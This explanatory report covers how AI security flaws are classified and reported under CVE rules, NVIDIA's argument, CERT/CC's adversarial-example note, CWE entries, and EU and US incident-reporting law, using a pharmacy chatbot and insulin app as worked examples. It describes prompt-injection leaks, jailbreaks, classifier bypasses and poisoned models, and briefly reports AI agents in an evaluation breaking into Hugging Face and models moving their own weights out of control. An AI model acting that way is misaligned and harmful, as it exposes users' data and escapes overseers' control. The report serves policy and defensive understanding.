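An AI problem is most likely to receive a CVE identifier if it lets an attacker do something security teams already recognise, such as reading private data or running code, through a particular product. Jailbreaks and invented facts usually don't receive one, and neither does the general weakness that lets attackers fool trained models. The CVE Program's rules don't exclude AI problems as such, but they advise against treating something as a vulnerability if it has no security impact or merely gets past an imperfect filter. The people who assign identifiers struggle with problems that all models share, and they often work for the company that made the product.

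### From a report to a record

The CVE Program authorises other organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign identifiers. They include software makers, research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounty programmes. Each works within a published scope, which for a software maker is often its own products. An organisation called a Root supervises a group of numbering authorities.

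Suppose the pharmacy bought its chatbot from a software company that sells the same product to 200 other pharmacies, and a researcher finds the leak. Under the CVE Program's rules, she must first go to the numbering authority whose scope fits best. If the software company is a numbering authority, it gets the first chance to assign an identifier, so it also makes the first decision about whether its own product has a vulnerability.

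If the company decides that a report describes a vulnerability, it has to work out how many vulnerabilities there are, counting two problems separately if engineers can fix them independently. It should then assign an identifier to each one if it has reasonable evidence of the vulnerability, the product is within its scope, and somebody has published the vulnerability or probably will. The vulnerability doesn't need to have a fix. The CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the vulnerability and its type or cause, and link to a public account of it.

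If the leak is already public, the question goes to the Root when the company refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. If the leak is still private and the company denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure, for which the rules themselves set no deadline. This gives her a reason to go public before the leak is fixed.

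If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, other authorities should accept that finding, but they have no corresponding duty to accept a supplier's denial.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a dispute of this kind, without naming the parties or the product. A vendor didn't consider a reported issue a vulnerability, and a second numbering authority took up the researcher's case. MITRE put the two in touch, and the second authority eventually published the record. The board clarified that the 72-hour expectation begins only once someone determines that a vulnerability exists. However, under the rules approved seven months later, the Root's 72 hours begin when it learns of the refusal, so a researcher could easily misjudge when to expect an answer.

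If a dispute is never resolved, the numbering authority can mark the record as disputed and add an explanation. In October 2025, some board members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions, while others preferred to show both sides and let the record's users judge.

The rules also allow identifiers for hosted services and provide a tag for them. If the pharmacy had built its own chatbot and ran it only on its own servers, it could fix the leak overnight without customers having to install anything. But if nobody else had published the leak or needed to act, the case for publishing it and assigning an identifier would rest mainly on whether it could cause significant harm, and the pharmacy would have little incentive to raise that question.

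### When AI finds the vulnerability

A vulnerability found by an AI tool is not necessarily an AI flaw. If a language model finds a memory error in a PDF viewer's code, the CVE record names the PDF viewer as the affected product, because its users need to know which version to replace.

The CVE Program has given these discoveries a lot of attention, partly because they add to the workload of the people who check reports. More than 700 people registered for a forum it held on the subject in July (CVE Program, 2026). According to the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies can also apply to join a six-month trial that lets them assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other suppliers' software. People must validate the findings, and the companies may assign an identifier only if the product's supplier isn't itself a numbering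 authority and nobody else has assigned one after 72 hours.

Under the pilot, these companies are also not to assign an identifier if an attack is technically possible but would require an unsupported installation or one with little real-world relevance to security. This is stricter than the general advice to assign one when in doubt. The rule applies to what the companies' models find and does not define what counts as a vulnerability in the models themselves.

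### The search for a position on AI

According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2023), board members meeting in July 2023 wanted to tell numbering authorities which AI problems the programme covered. They gave one example: "a model training issue is not a vulnerability". They agreed to invite the chipmaker NVIDIA, which had raised concerns about the subject, to their August meeting. They also decided that they needed more time than the next revision of the rules allowed.

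Version 4.0.0 of the rules followed in May 2024. It apparently already contained the rule against basing CVE decisions solely on whether a product uses AI, since neither of the two later revisions lists that rule as a change. The rule doesn't define which AI problems qualify.

According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the CVE programme formed an AI Working Group in August 2024 to work out which AI problems should receive an identifier. One of the group's early suggestions was that a prompt injection generally wouldn't qualify if it only gets past a filter, but could if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. The discharge letter that makes the pharmacy's chatbot send out a customer's prescriptions would therefore qualify more easily than a hidden line that makes the chatbot swear at her.

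The group's written guidance took longer than planned. In January 2025, the group was drafting a document for the board, and members agreed to a blog post so that the eventual guidance wouldn't surprise anyone (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). By the end of April, the CVE Program expected the group to review a first draft of an AI "playbook" on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. Later minutes gave 7 July as the date for a first draft.

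On 1 October 2025, the board discussed a draft for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft focused on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, in which opening a model file can run code an attacker has hidden in it. According to the CVE Program, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and broadly supported a proposal to publish worked examples on the CVE website.

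At that meeting the board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it is unclear whether the group has published it since. The rules that took effect in August 2026 list six documents that may help people interpret them, but not the playbook. Numbering authorities that follow only the rules still have to apply general principles to AI.

### Three decided cases

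Two cases from 2019 involved security products that used machine learning to recognise threats. Proofpoint's email filter scored incoming messages and left the scores in the headers, where recipients could read them. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the filter, study which emails it scored favourably, and write malicious emails that the original would also score favourably. This problem received the identifier CVE-2019-20634.

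The other product was Cylance's antivirus program. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding text from a video game to the end of a malicious file often made the program classify the file as harmless. This problem also let attackers past a classifier, but it did not receive an identifier.

Neither decision is binding today, but the current rules suggest a reason to treat the two cases differently. Under those rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Proofpoint's product had a specific flaw because it exposed scores that the company could have kept private, whereas Cylance's program had learned to rely on the wrong features. Still, the researchers could reuse the same text on many different files, and someone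 could reasonably argue that a scanner with such a general bypass is fundamentally ineffective.

The same rule probably excludes most jailbreaks. A guardrail that refuses dangerous requests is a detection technique, and people expect it to miss some. A numbering authority would need evidence of a more specific flaw, such as a guardrail that stops working whenever a message exceeds a certain length.

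The prompt injection flaw in GitLab was an easier case. GitLab makes a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in entries called issues, some of them private. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab, which is a numbering authority for its own products, published the flaw as CVE-2024-3303 and released corrected versions. The attack involved a language model, but the record lists GitLab's software, the information at risk was confidential, and customers could install an update. The pharmacy's leak closely resembles this case.

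### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* recommends this pattern as a general rule. NVIDIA argues that a model is a file of numbers that other software loads and uses, and that this software should receive the CVE identifiers because it contains the vulnerabilities.

NVIDIA compares most attacks on models to attacks on a database through a faulty website. If the website passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, an attacker can type commands and extract secret data. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the website. In NVIDIA's view, an attacker who copies a model by asking it millions of questions has exploited a service that allowed unlimited questions. Likewise, an attacker who recovers training data, or tricks the model into giving a wrong label, has received a normal output from a system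 that should have controlled access or noticed the attack.

Before giving a model an identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It makes one narrow exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because an identifier would let users identify the compromised file and stop using it. NVIDIA seems more willing to assign identifiers in this case than the board was in 2023, when the board gave training issues as an example of what isn't a vulnerability.

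NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it distributes models and would be accountable for any CVE identifiers assigned to them. But it also makes frameworks, the software that loads and runs models, and its proposal would keep those fully subject to CVE reports. The argument deserves an answer on its merits.

One weakness in NVIDIA's account is that it describes the CVE definition as requiring a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It omits the other half of the definition, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to break a security policy. A model could meet that half more easily. NVIDIA also says identifiers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the CVE rules recommend assigning them whether or not a fix is available.

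The comparison with databases is only partly convincing. Website programmers have a dependable way to keep a visitor's text separate from database commands, so a programmer who doesn't use it has made a mistake, but nobody has an equally dependable way to make a language model treat a discharge letter purely as data. For the leak, the pharmacy can limit the damage enough by restricting which records the model may fetch. It is less clear what the surrounding software should do if the model's whole job is to judge what an image shows.

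NVIDIA's second question is harder to answer. If the same jailbreak works on 50 models, 50 records that offer no remedy would only give a hospital's security team more to read. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* makes a similar objection to a call from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for a CVE-like system for AI models. It argues that CVE records already create a lot of noise, and that AI systems would make this worse because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* advocates building new standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest too.

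### A vulnerability that belongs to nobody

In 2020, CERT/CC published a note about a problem shared by many classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The problem affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, a method in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker can use similar calculations to adjust an input to increase the errors, for example by altering a picture of a stop sign until the model labels it a speed limit sign. The note has a CERT/CC number, VU#425163, but no CVE identifier.

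Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would happen if it had one. Three of the four had helped write the note. They took the CVE rules of the time and applied them in order:

1. If a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, it was one. This didn't help, because gradient descent has no owner. No company or standards body maintains it.
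2. A problem should count if it violated a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could be such a policy. A classifier might make only one mistake in 1,000 ordinary cases, but an attacker can present it with nothing but the cases it gets wrong.
3. A problem might also count if it had a negative impact. Some systems would be unaffected, but others would almost certainly suffer.
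4. If there was no secure way to use a shared method, every product that used it would share one identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so a single identifier would cover them all.

CVE-2004-2761 was a precedent. It covers a weakness in MD5, a method of computing short fingerprints for files. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, VU#425163 seemed to qualify for an identifier.

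Several of them, and several of CERT/CC's analysts, were still inclined to call it a weakness. They were troubled that it had no owner, and pointed out that attackers can't reach every model equally easily. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly. The only known remedy here was to surround the model with other defences, so an identifier would have put those staff in breach of policy with no way to comply. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

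They also tried to rate the problem on the usual severity scale, which is based on the reasonable worst case. Because a misled classifier might be steering a car, the problem scored the maximum of 10. They doubted that this score was reasonable and suspected that the scale was unsuitable for an algorithm with so many possible uses.

The current rules keep the test about secure use. If a shared function can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If it can't, one identifier covers them all. The test supports NVIDIA's position on the pharmacy's leak, because a login check would make it safe to connect the model to the database. For a camera that has to interpret whatever people put beside the road, the test suggests a shared identifier for the method, unless an added safeguard counts as a secure way to use it.

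Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was two well-known models for detecting people in images, which missed anyone wearing a T-shirt with a certain printed pattern. A record about those models could offer more specific advice than one about gradient descent. For example, a building's owner could switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that fools a heat sensor is harder to make, or require staff to wear uniforms. But every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every released model would have had at least one unresolved identifier. Spring and colleagues worried that researchers might think the identifiers counted against their work and stop sharing models.

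A flaw in a machine learning model may already have received a CVE identifier once. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, which unlocks Apple devices by recognising the owner's face, and Apple said it fixed the problem by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, so the case doesn't show exactly what was wrong with the models, but it does show that a supplier could regard changing a model as the fix for a vulnerability with a CVE identifier. Face ID is a security feature and belongs to Apple, so the case avoids two of the difficulties that CERT/CC's analysts had with gradient descent.

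### Naming the weakness instead

The analysts who preferred to call VU#425163 a weakness could classify it under CWE-1039, which was already in MITRE's list of weaknesses. That entry covers recognition systems that don't adequately handle inputs altered to fool them. MITRE added two entries for generative AI in 2024. According to Cisco, a working group of experts from several technical fields has helped extend the list to AI.

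CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. This describes the mistake behind the discharge letter attack and would also fit GitLab's case. CWE-1426 covers products that don't adequately check what a generative model produces. The check can concern security, privacy, or whether the content is what the developer intended.

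CWE-1426 is the closest match in the CVE system for the pharmacy's wrong dose because the entry mentions content. If the chatbot passes on the model's number without checking it against a table of doses, the product fails to validate the model's output. A numbering authority would still look for a security impact before assigning an identifier, so the wrong dose could result from a recognised weakness but have no CVE record.

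### How many records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) estimated how often published CVE records involve AI. The study used a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain, and those about adversarial attacks on AI. One part of the system proposed a classification and another criticised it. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of such attacks.

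About 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) were relevant to AI. Traditional vulnerabilities in AI products made up about 1.05% of all records (roughly 1,340). If the remaining AI-relevant records were all adversarial, there were about 670 adversarial records. These proportions are consistent with the working group's view that most issues arise in the software around a model.

The adversarial figure is the least certain, because the category is so rare that a small error rate could change it greatly. About 126,000 of the records were unrelated to AI. If the agents had wrongly labelled 0.5% of those as adversarial, they would have added 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category seems to contain. The total also depends on how Maugeri defined an AI problem, since an ordinary bug in a program that loads models could be counted or left out.

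Published records also can't show how often numbering authorities reject AI problems. The CVE list doesn't include Cylance's bypass, any jailbreak that a vendor sent to its content team, or any leak that a company fixed on its own servers without telling anyone. A low share of adversarial records could mean that such attacks are rare, that researchers don't request identifiers because they don't expect to get them, or that vendors refuse their requests.

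## What counts as a reportable AI problem in EU law?

EU law has no single category of reportable AI problem. The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the rules on medical devices each require companies to report certain events, but they differ on whether someone must be harmed and whether an attacker must be involved. The Product Liability Directive requires no reports, but it determines when a company must compensate people its product has injured.

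Suppose a company sells an insulin pen with a phone app. The app reads the patient's blood sugar record and suggests her next dose, using a large language model that the company licenses from an AI developer. The readings reach the app through a household hub, which the same company sells for connecting lamps and thermostats. The model misreads a gap in the record and suggests 24 units of insulin instead of 8. The patient injects them, passes out from low blood sugar and spends two nights in hospital.

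Now suppose the record has no gap, but an intruder exploits a mistake in the hub's software to raise the readings. The app again suggests 24 units, and the patient again ends up in hospital.

### Serious incidents in the AI Act

*Article 3* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that has at least one of these results, whether directly or indirectly:

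- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't mention an attacker or anyone's intentions. It requires one of the listed results, so a dangerous suggestion that the patient ignores is not a serious incident.

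The Act leaves "incident" undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, or to reach the performance that the provider states in its technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. This is partly a policy-violation definition, with the technical documentation used in the way that Cattell and colleagues use the model card. But the insulin company couldn't avoid reports by promising little in its documentation, because the draft distinguishes only loosely between incidents and malfunctions and lists "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples.

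Under the draft, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. This can be true even when a person acts between the malfunction and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers harm. The insulin case is similar, since the patient injects the dose the app suggests.

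The draft excludes harm caused by users who use the system in a wrong and unexpected way, but it doesn't discuss outsiders who tamper with the data. After the attack, the company could argue that its app calculated correctly from false readings and that the intruder caused the overdose. The causation test weakens that argument because the patient would not have injected 24 units without the app's suggestion.

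The Commission reads the fundamental rights category narrowly, although the category looks broad enough to include any leak of personal data. It would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. If the pharmacy's chatbot leaked one neighbour's prescription, that would almost certainly not qualify, though a leak of every customer's records might. Data protection law covers many of the leaks that this reading excludes. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, and the organisation responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

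The thresholds for infrastructure and property are also high. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include destroyed equipment that can't readily be replaced and patient records that can't be reconstructed. If a hospital loses its computers for a day and then restores everything from backups, the disruption might be serious, but it would not be irreversible.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft shows how the Commission was inclined to read the Act, but it doesn't bind a court, and several of its examples are still blank.

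### Who has to report, and from when

The reporting duty is in *Article 73*, which the European Commission publishes with the latest amendments. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, who must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the serious incident occurred. They must do so as soon as they establish a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest within:

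- 2 days of becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states)
- 10 days, if a person has died
- 15 days in other cases

A provider can send an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This matters for AI products because if a company replaces a model overnight, the error may become impossible to reproduce.

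High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They also include certain AI systems in products that already need outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I, such as the medical device rules. The insulin app would normally belong to this group. The pharmacy's chatbot probably isn't high-risk if the pharmacy offers it only for questions about existing prescriptions. In that case, Article 73 would not require anyone to report the serious harm to a customer who bled after taking an invented dose. The classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

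An exception removes most of the reporting duty for providers of medical devices. They report only infringements of fundamental rights to the AI Act authorities, while injuries go through the existing medical device system. The draft guidance leaves the space for an example of this exception blank. A reportable case might be an AI system that recommends doses and makes far more errors for one ethnic group than for others, if this happens on a large scale.

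In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products such as the insulin app. During negotiations, the Parliament proposed moving all the product laws in Annex I's main list to a section where few of the Act's rules apply directly. The Council of the EU (2026) found no support for this among the member states, partly because it would have largely exempted sectors such as medical devices and toys from the high-risk rules. The final regulation moved only the machinery law to that section.

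The Omnibus leaves it unclear whether Article 73 already applies. It postponed three sections of Chapter III but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 73 and has applied since 2 August 2026. Read literally, this means that providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so it is unclear who these providers are. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes "the rules on high-risk AI systems" as postponed, without making an exception for incident reports. It therefore seems more likely that providers have no enforceable duty under Article 73 before December 2027.

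Some products may be exempt even then. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. If the company started selling its app in 2027 and never significantly changed its design, the high-risk rules might never apply. That seems more likely for a simple dose calculator than for a language model, which developers replace often.

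### Risk, misuse and attack

The AI Act also covers dangers that have not hurt anyone yet. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. Article 79 deals with AI systems "presenting a risk". The definition, borrowed from general product law, covers systems that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable, given their intended purpose or their normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

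Article 79 lets market surveillance authorities act before anyone is injured. If they find that such a system doesn't comply with the Act, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. For a medical device, they would generally use the equivalent procedure in device law. A separate rule, in the postponed part of the Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate and inform the authorities once it learns that the system presents a risk. From August 2028, the insulin company could therefore have to report the app's tendency to misread gaps even if every patient had noticed the error in time. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit this duty where device law protects people equally well.

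Providers have to plan for misuse only if it is "reasonably foreseeable". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The misuse can be deliberate. Developers know that users will try to jailbreak a popular chatbot, so a common jailbreak could count, while an elaborate new attack might not.

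The Omnibus is more specific about one kind of misuse. From 2 December 2026 it prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending anyone to make such material, if the system's design makes it a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards have to take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system outside personal, non-professional activity, breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

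Article 15 separates accidents from attacks more explicitly. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The robustness rule covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the AI. It applies to the gap in the patient's record. The cybersecurity rule covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Its listed attacks include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The intruder's false readings fall under this rule, although the mistake that let the intruder in is in the hub.

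A jailbreak is harder to classify because the person typing it is usually an authorised user. A customer who jailbreaks a pharmacy's chatbot is not obviously a third party, but has no permission to remove its rules either. A breach of Article 15 makes the product non-compliant, and the provider has to correct it whether or not anyone has been hurt, but the breach is not itself a serious incident.

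### Incidents caused by general-purpose models

The developer of the language model inside the insulin app may have duties of its own. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, because their failures could affect many people through many products. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

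The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions only AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system when someone builds it into a product. For models, the draft guidance points to Commitment 9 in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can follow this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The code uses the harms listed in Article 3 and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the model itself transfers them out of its developer's control.

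Developers who follow the code send the first report within these times, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

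They update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, the Commission has published a standard form.

The cybersecurity category matters when an AI system breaks into computers without injuring anyone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported that about 700 agents took part. An intrusion like this easily fits the code's list, but it fits Article 3 only if it also causes one of the harms listed there, for example by infringing data protection law on a large scale.

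Commentators disagree about how far the reporting duty extends. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that the Act required OpenAI's report. A developer that has signed the code will find it hard to argue that a serious breach is unreportable, while one that hasn't signed can more easily argue that the Act's own list is complete.

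In the insulin case, the model's developer would have 15 days to report in both versions, if its model has systemic risk and contributed to the overdose. The five-day limit probably wouldn't apply to the attack, because the intruder broke into the hub rather than the model. The developer might not learn that anyone was hurt until the insulin company told it.

### Where there has to be a malicious actor

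The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Its definitions require progressively more of an attacker:

| Term | Meaning | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit | No |
| Exploitable vulnerability | A vulnerability that an adversary could effectively use in practical operating conditions | A possible one |
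| Actively exploited vulnerability | A vulnerability that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission | An actual one |

A plain vulnerability doesn't need an attacker, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat to include any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems or the people who use them. ISO/IEC 27005 is similarly broad.

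The reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 and covers only actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to Scandog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?*, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who breaks into her own hub and tells the manufacturer does not trigger the duty. The manufacturer still has to deal with the vulnerability and may report it voluntarily.

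After becoming aware of active exploitation, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. The manufacturer uses a shared online platform to send each notification simultaneously to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national cybersecurity response team.

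Guidance that the Commission published in July 2026 explains when these periods begin. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer is "aware" once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that someone is exploiting the vulnerability. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, says a customer complaint or a media report can start the periods. The duty also covers products sold before the Act's other rules apply, and the firm says it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for past attacks.

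Severe incidents are a partial exception to the requirement that an attacker be involved. Under the Act, an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. The first condition does not mention malice, so a faulty update that made every hub publish its owner's readings could qualify. However, the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the example of an attacker slipping malicious code into a manufacturer's updates. A manufacturer could cite this to argue that the duty is mainly about attacks.

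The exploitable category will matter from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers may no longer put products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Products that contain language models could have trouble meeting this requirement. If the hub had a voice assistant that anyone could hijack through prompt injection, the manufacturer might know about the vulnerability and have no complete fix. Vassilev's result suggests that some adversarial prompt will always get through. The Act applies the requirement on the basis of a risk assessment, so a manufacturer could limit what a hijacked assistant can do and argue that no exploitable vulnerability remains in practice. That argument would be harder to make for an assistant that could change a patient's glucose readings.

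The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the medical device regulation, so it doesn't apply to the pen and its app. The hub is an ordinary household product, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. If the company had sold the hub specifically as an accessory for the pen, the hub would probably fall under the medical device regulation too, and this 24-hour duty would not apply.

### Defects and compensation

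The Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after sale, how it interacts with connected products, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless or meant harm. A court can presume a defect if, for example, the product broke mandatory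 safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage.

If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the directive doesn't let the manufacturer reduce its liability to the victim because of the third party's role. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. The insulin patient could therefore claim after either the accident or the attack. In the accident she would point to the app's wrong dose, and in the attack to the hub's poor security, the app's failure to flag an implausible reading, or both. If the manufacturer could have prevented the attack with a security update that it failed to supply, it couldn't escape liability by arguing that the hub was safe when it left the factory.

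The directive is also relevant to the dispute over documented flaws. According to its recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, because safety is judged by what the public at large is entitled to expect. A statement in the app's model card that the app "sometimes suggests excessive doses" would therefore not be enough to defeat a claim. This position is much closer to Longpre and colleagues' implied policy than to Cattell and colleagues' written scope.

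The directive provides compensation for only some of the harms an AI flaw can cause: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Loss of privacy isn't enough by itself. The neighbour whose prescription leaked from the pharmacy's chatbot would need to show one of these harms, such as a medically recognised psychological injury, or claim under data protection law instead.

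### The two overdoses

The medical device regulation of 2017 imposes the most important duty for the hospital stay itself. Under it, a serious incident includes a malfunction that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The insulin company must report to the national authority for medical devices within 15 days, within 10 if the patient dies or her health deteriorates seriously and unexpectedly, or within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. These rules apply whether or not there was an attacker. Manufacturers are also expected to consider information security under them, so the company would take a considerable risk by not reporting the attack.

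If the company and its customers are in the EU and the events happen after the directive's start date in December 2026, the duties look like this:

| Law | The model misreads a gap | An intruder alters the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device regulation | Company reports to the national device authority within 10 or 15 days | The same |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably no duty yet; later, only for infringements of fundamental rights | The same |
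| AI Act, Article 55 and the code | Model's developer reports to the AI Office within 15 days, if the model has systemic risk | The same, if the model contributed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty | Company warns ENISA and the national response team within 24 hours about the hub, and notifies them fully within 72 |
| GDPR | Probably no duty, because there was no security breach | Company notifies the data protection authority within 72 hours, because someone altered health data |
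| Product Liability Directive | No report; patient can claim compensation if the product is new enough | The same |

The company might have to file three reports for the attack but only one for the accident, although the patient received the same dose in both cases. It would also have to tell the cybersecurity authorities about the attack well before it had to tell the device authority. The earlier deadline makes sense because the intruder could be altering other patients' readings. But the app could also be misreading gaps in other patients' records, and the company would have at least 10 days to report that unless it recognised a serious threat to public health.

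If the patient had noticed that 24 units looked wrong and injected 8, the company would probably still have to report the malfunction under the medical device regulation, because it might have led to serious harm. The malfunction would not count as a serious incident under the AI Act. Whether or not the attack hurt the patient, the company would have to warn the cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours, because a malicious actor had exploited the hub. If she was unhurt, she would have no claim for personal injury under the Product Liability Directive.

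## How do the United States, China and the OECD define AI problems?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report a short list of events, most of which involve death or injury. The United States has no general federal equivalent. The OECD defines AI incidents much more broadly but can't require anyone to report them. China has an official classification of AI risks, but its reporting duties come from separate rules on cybersecurity incidents and illegal content. All of these systems cover more than attacks.

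### The same four events in three states

California acted first with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
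- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
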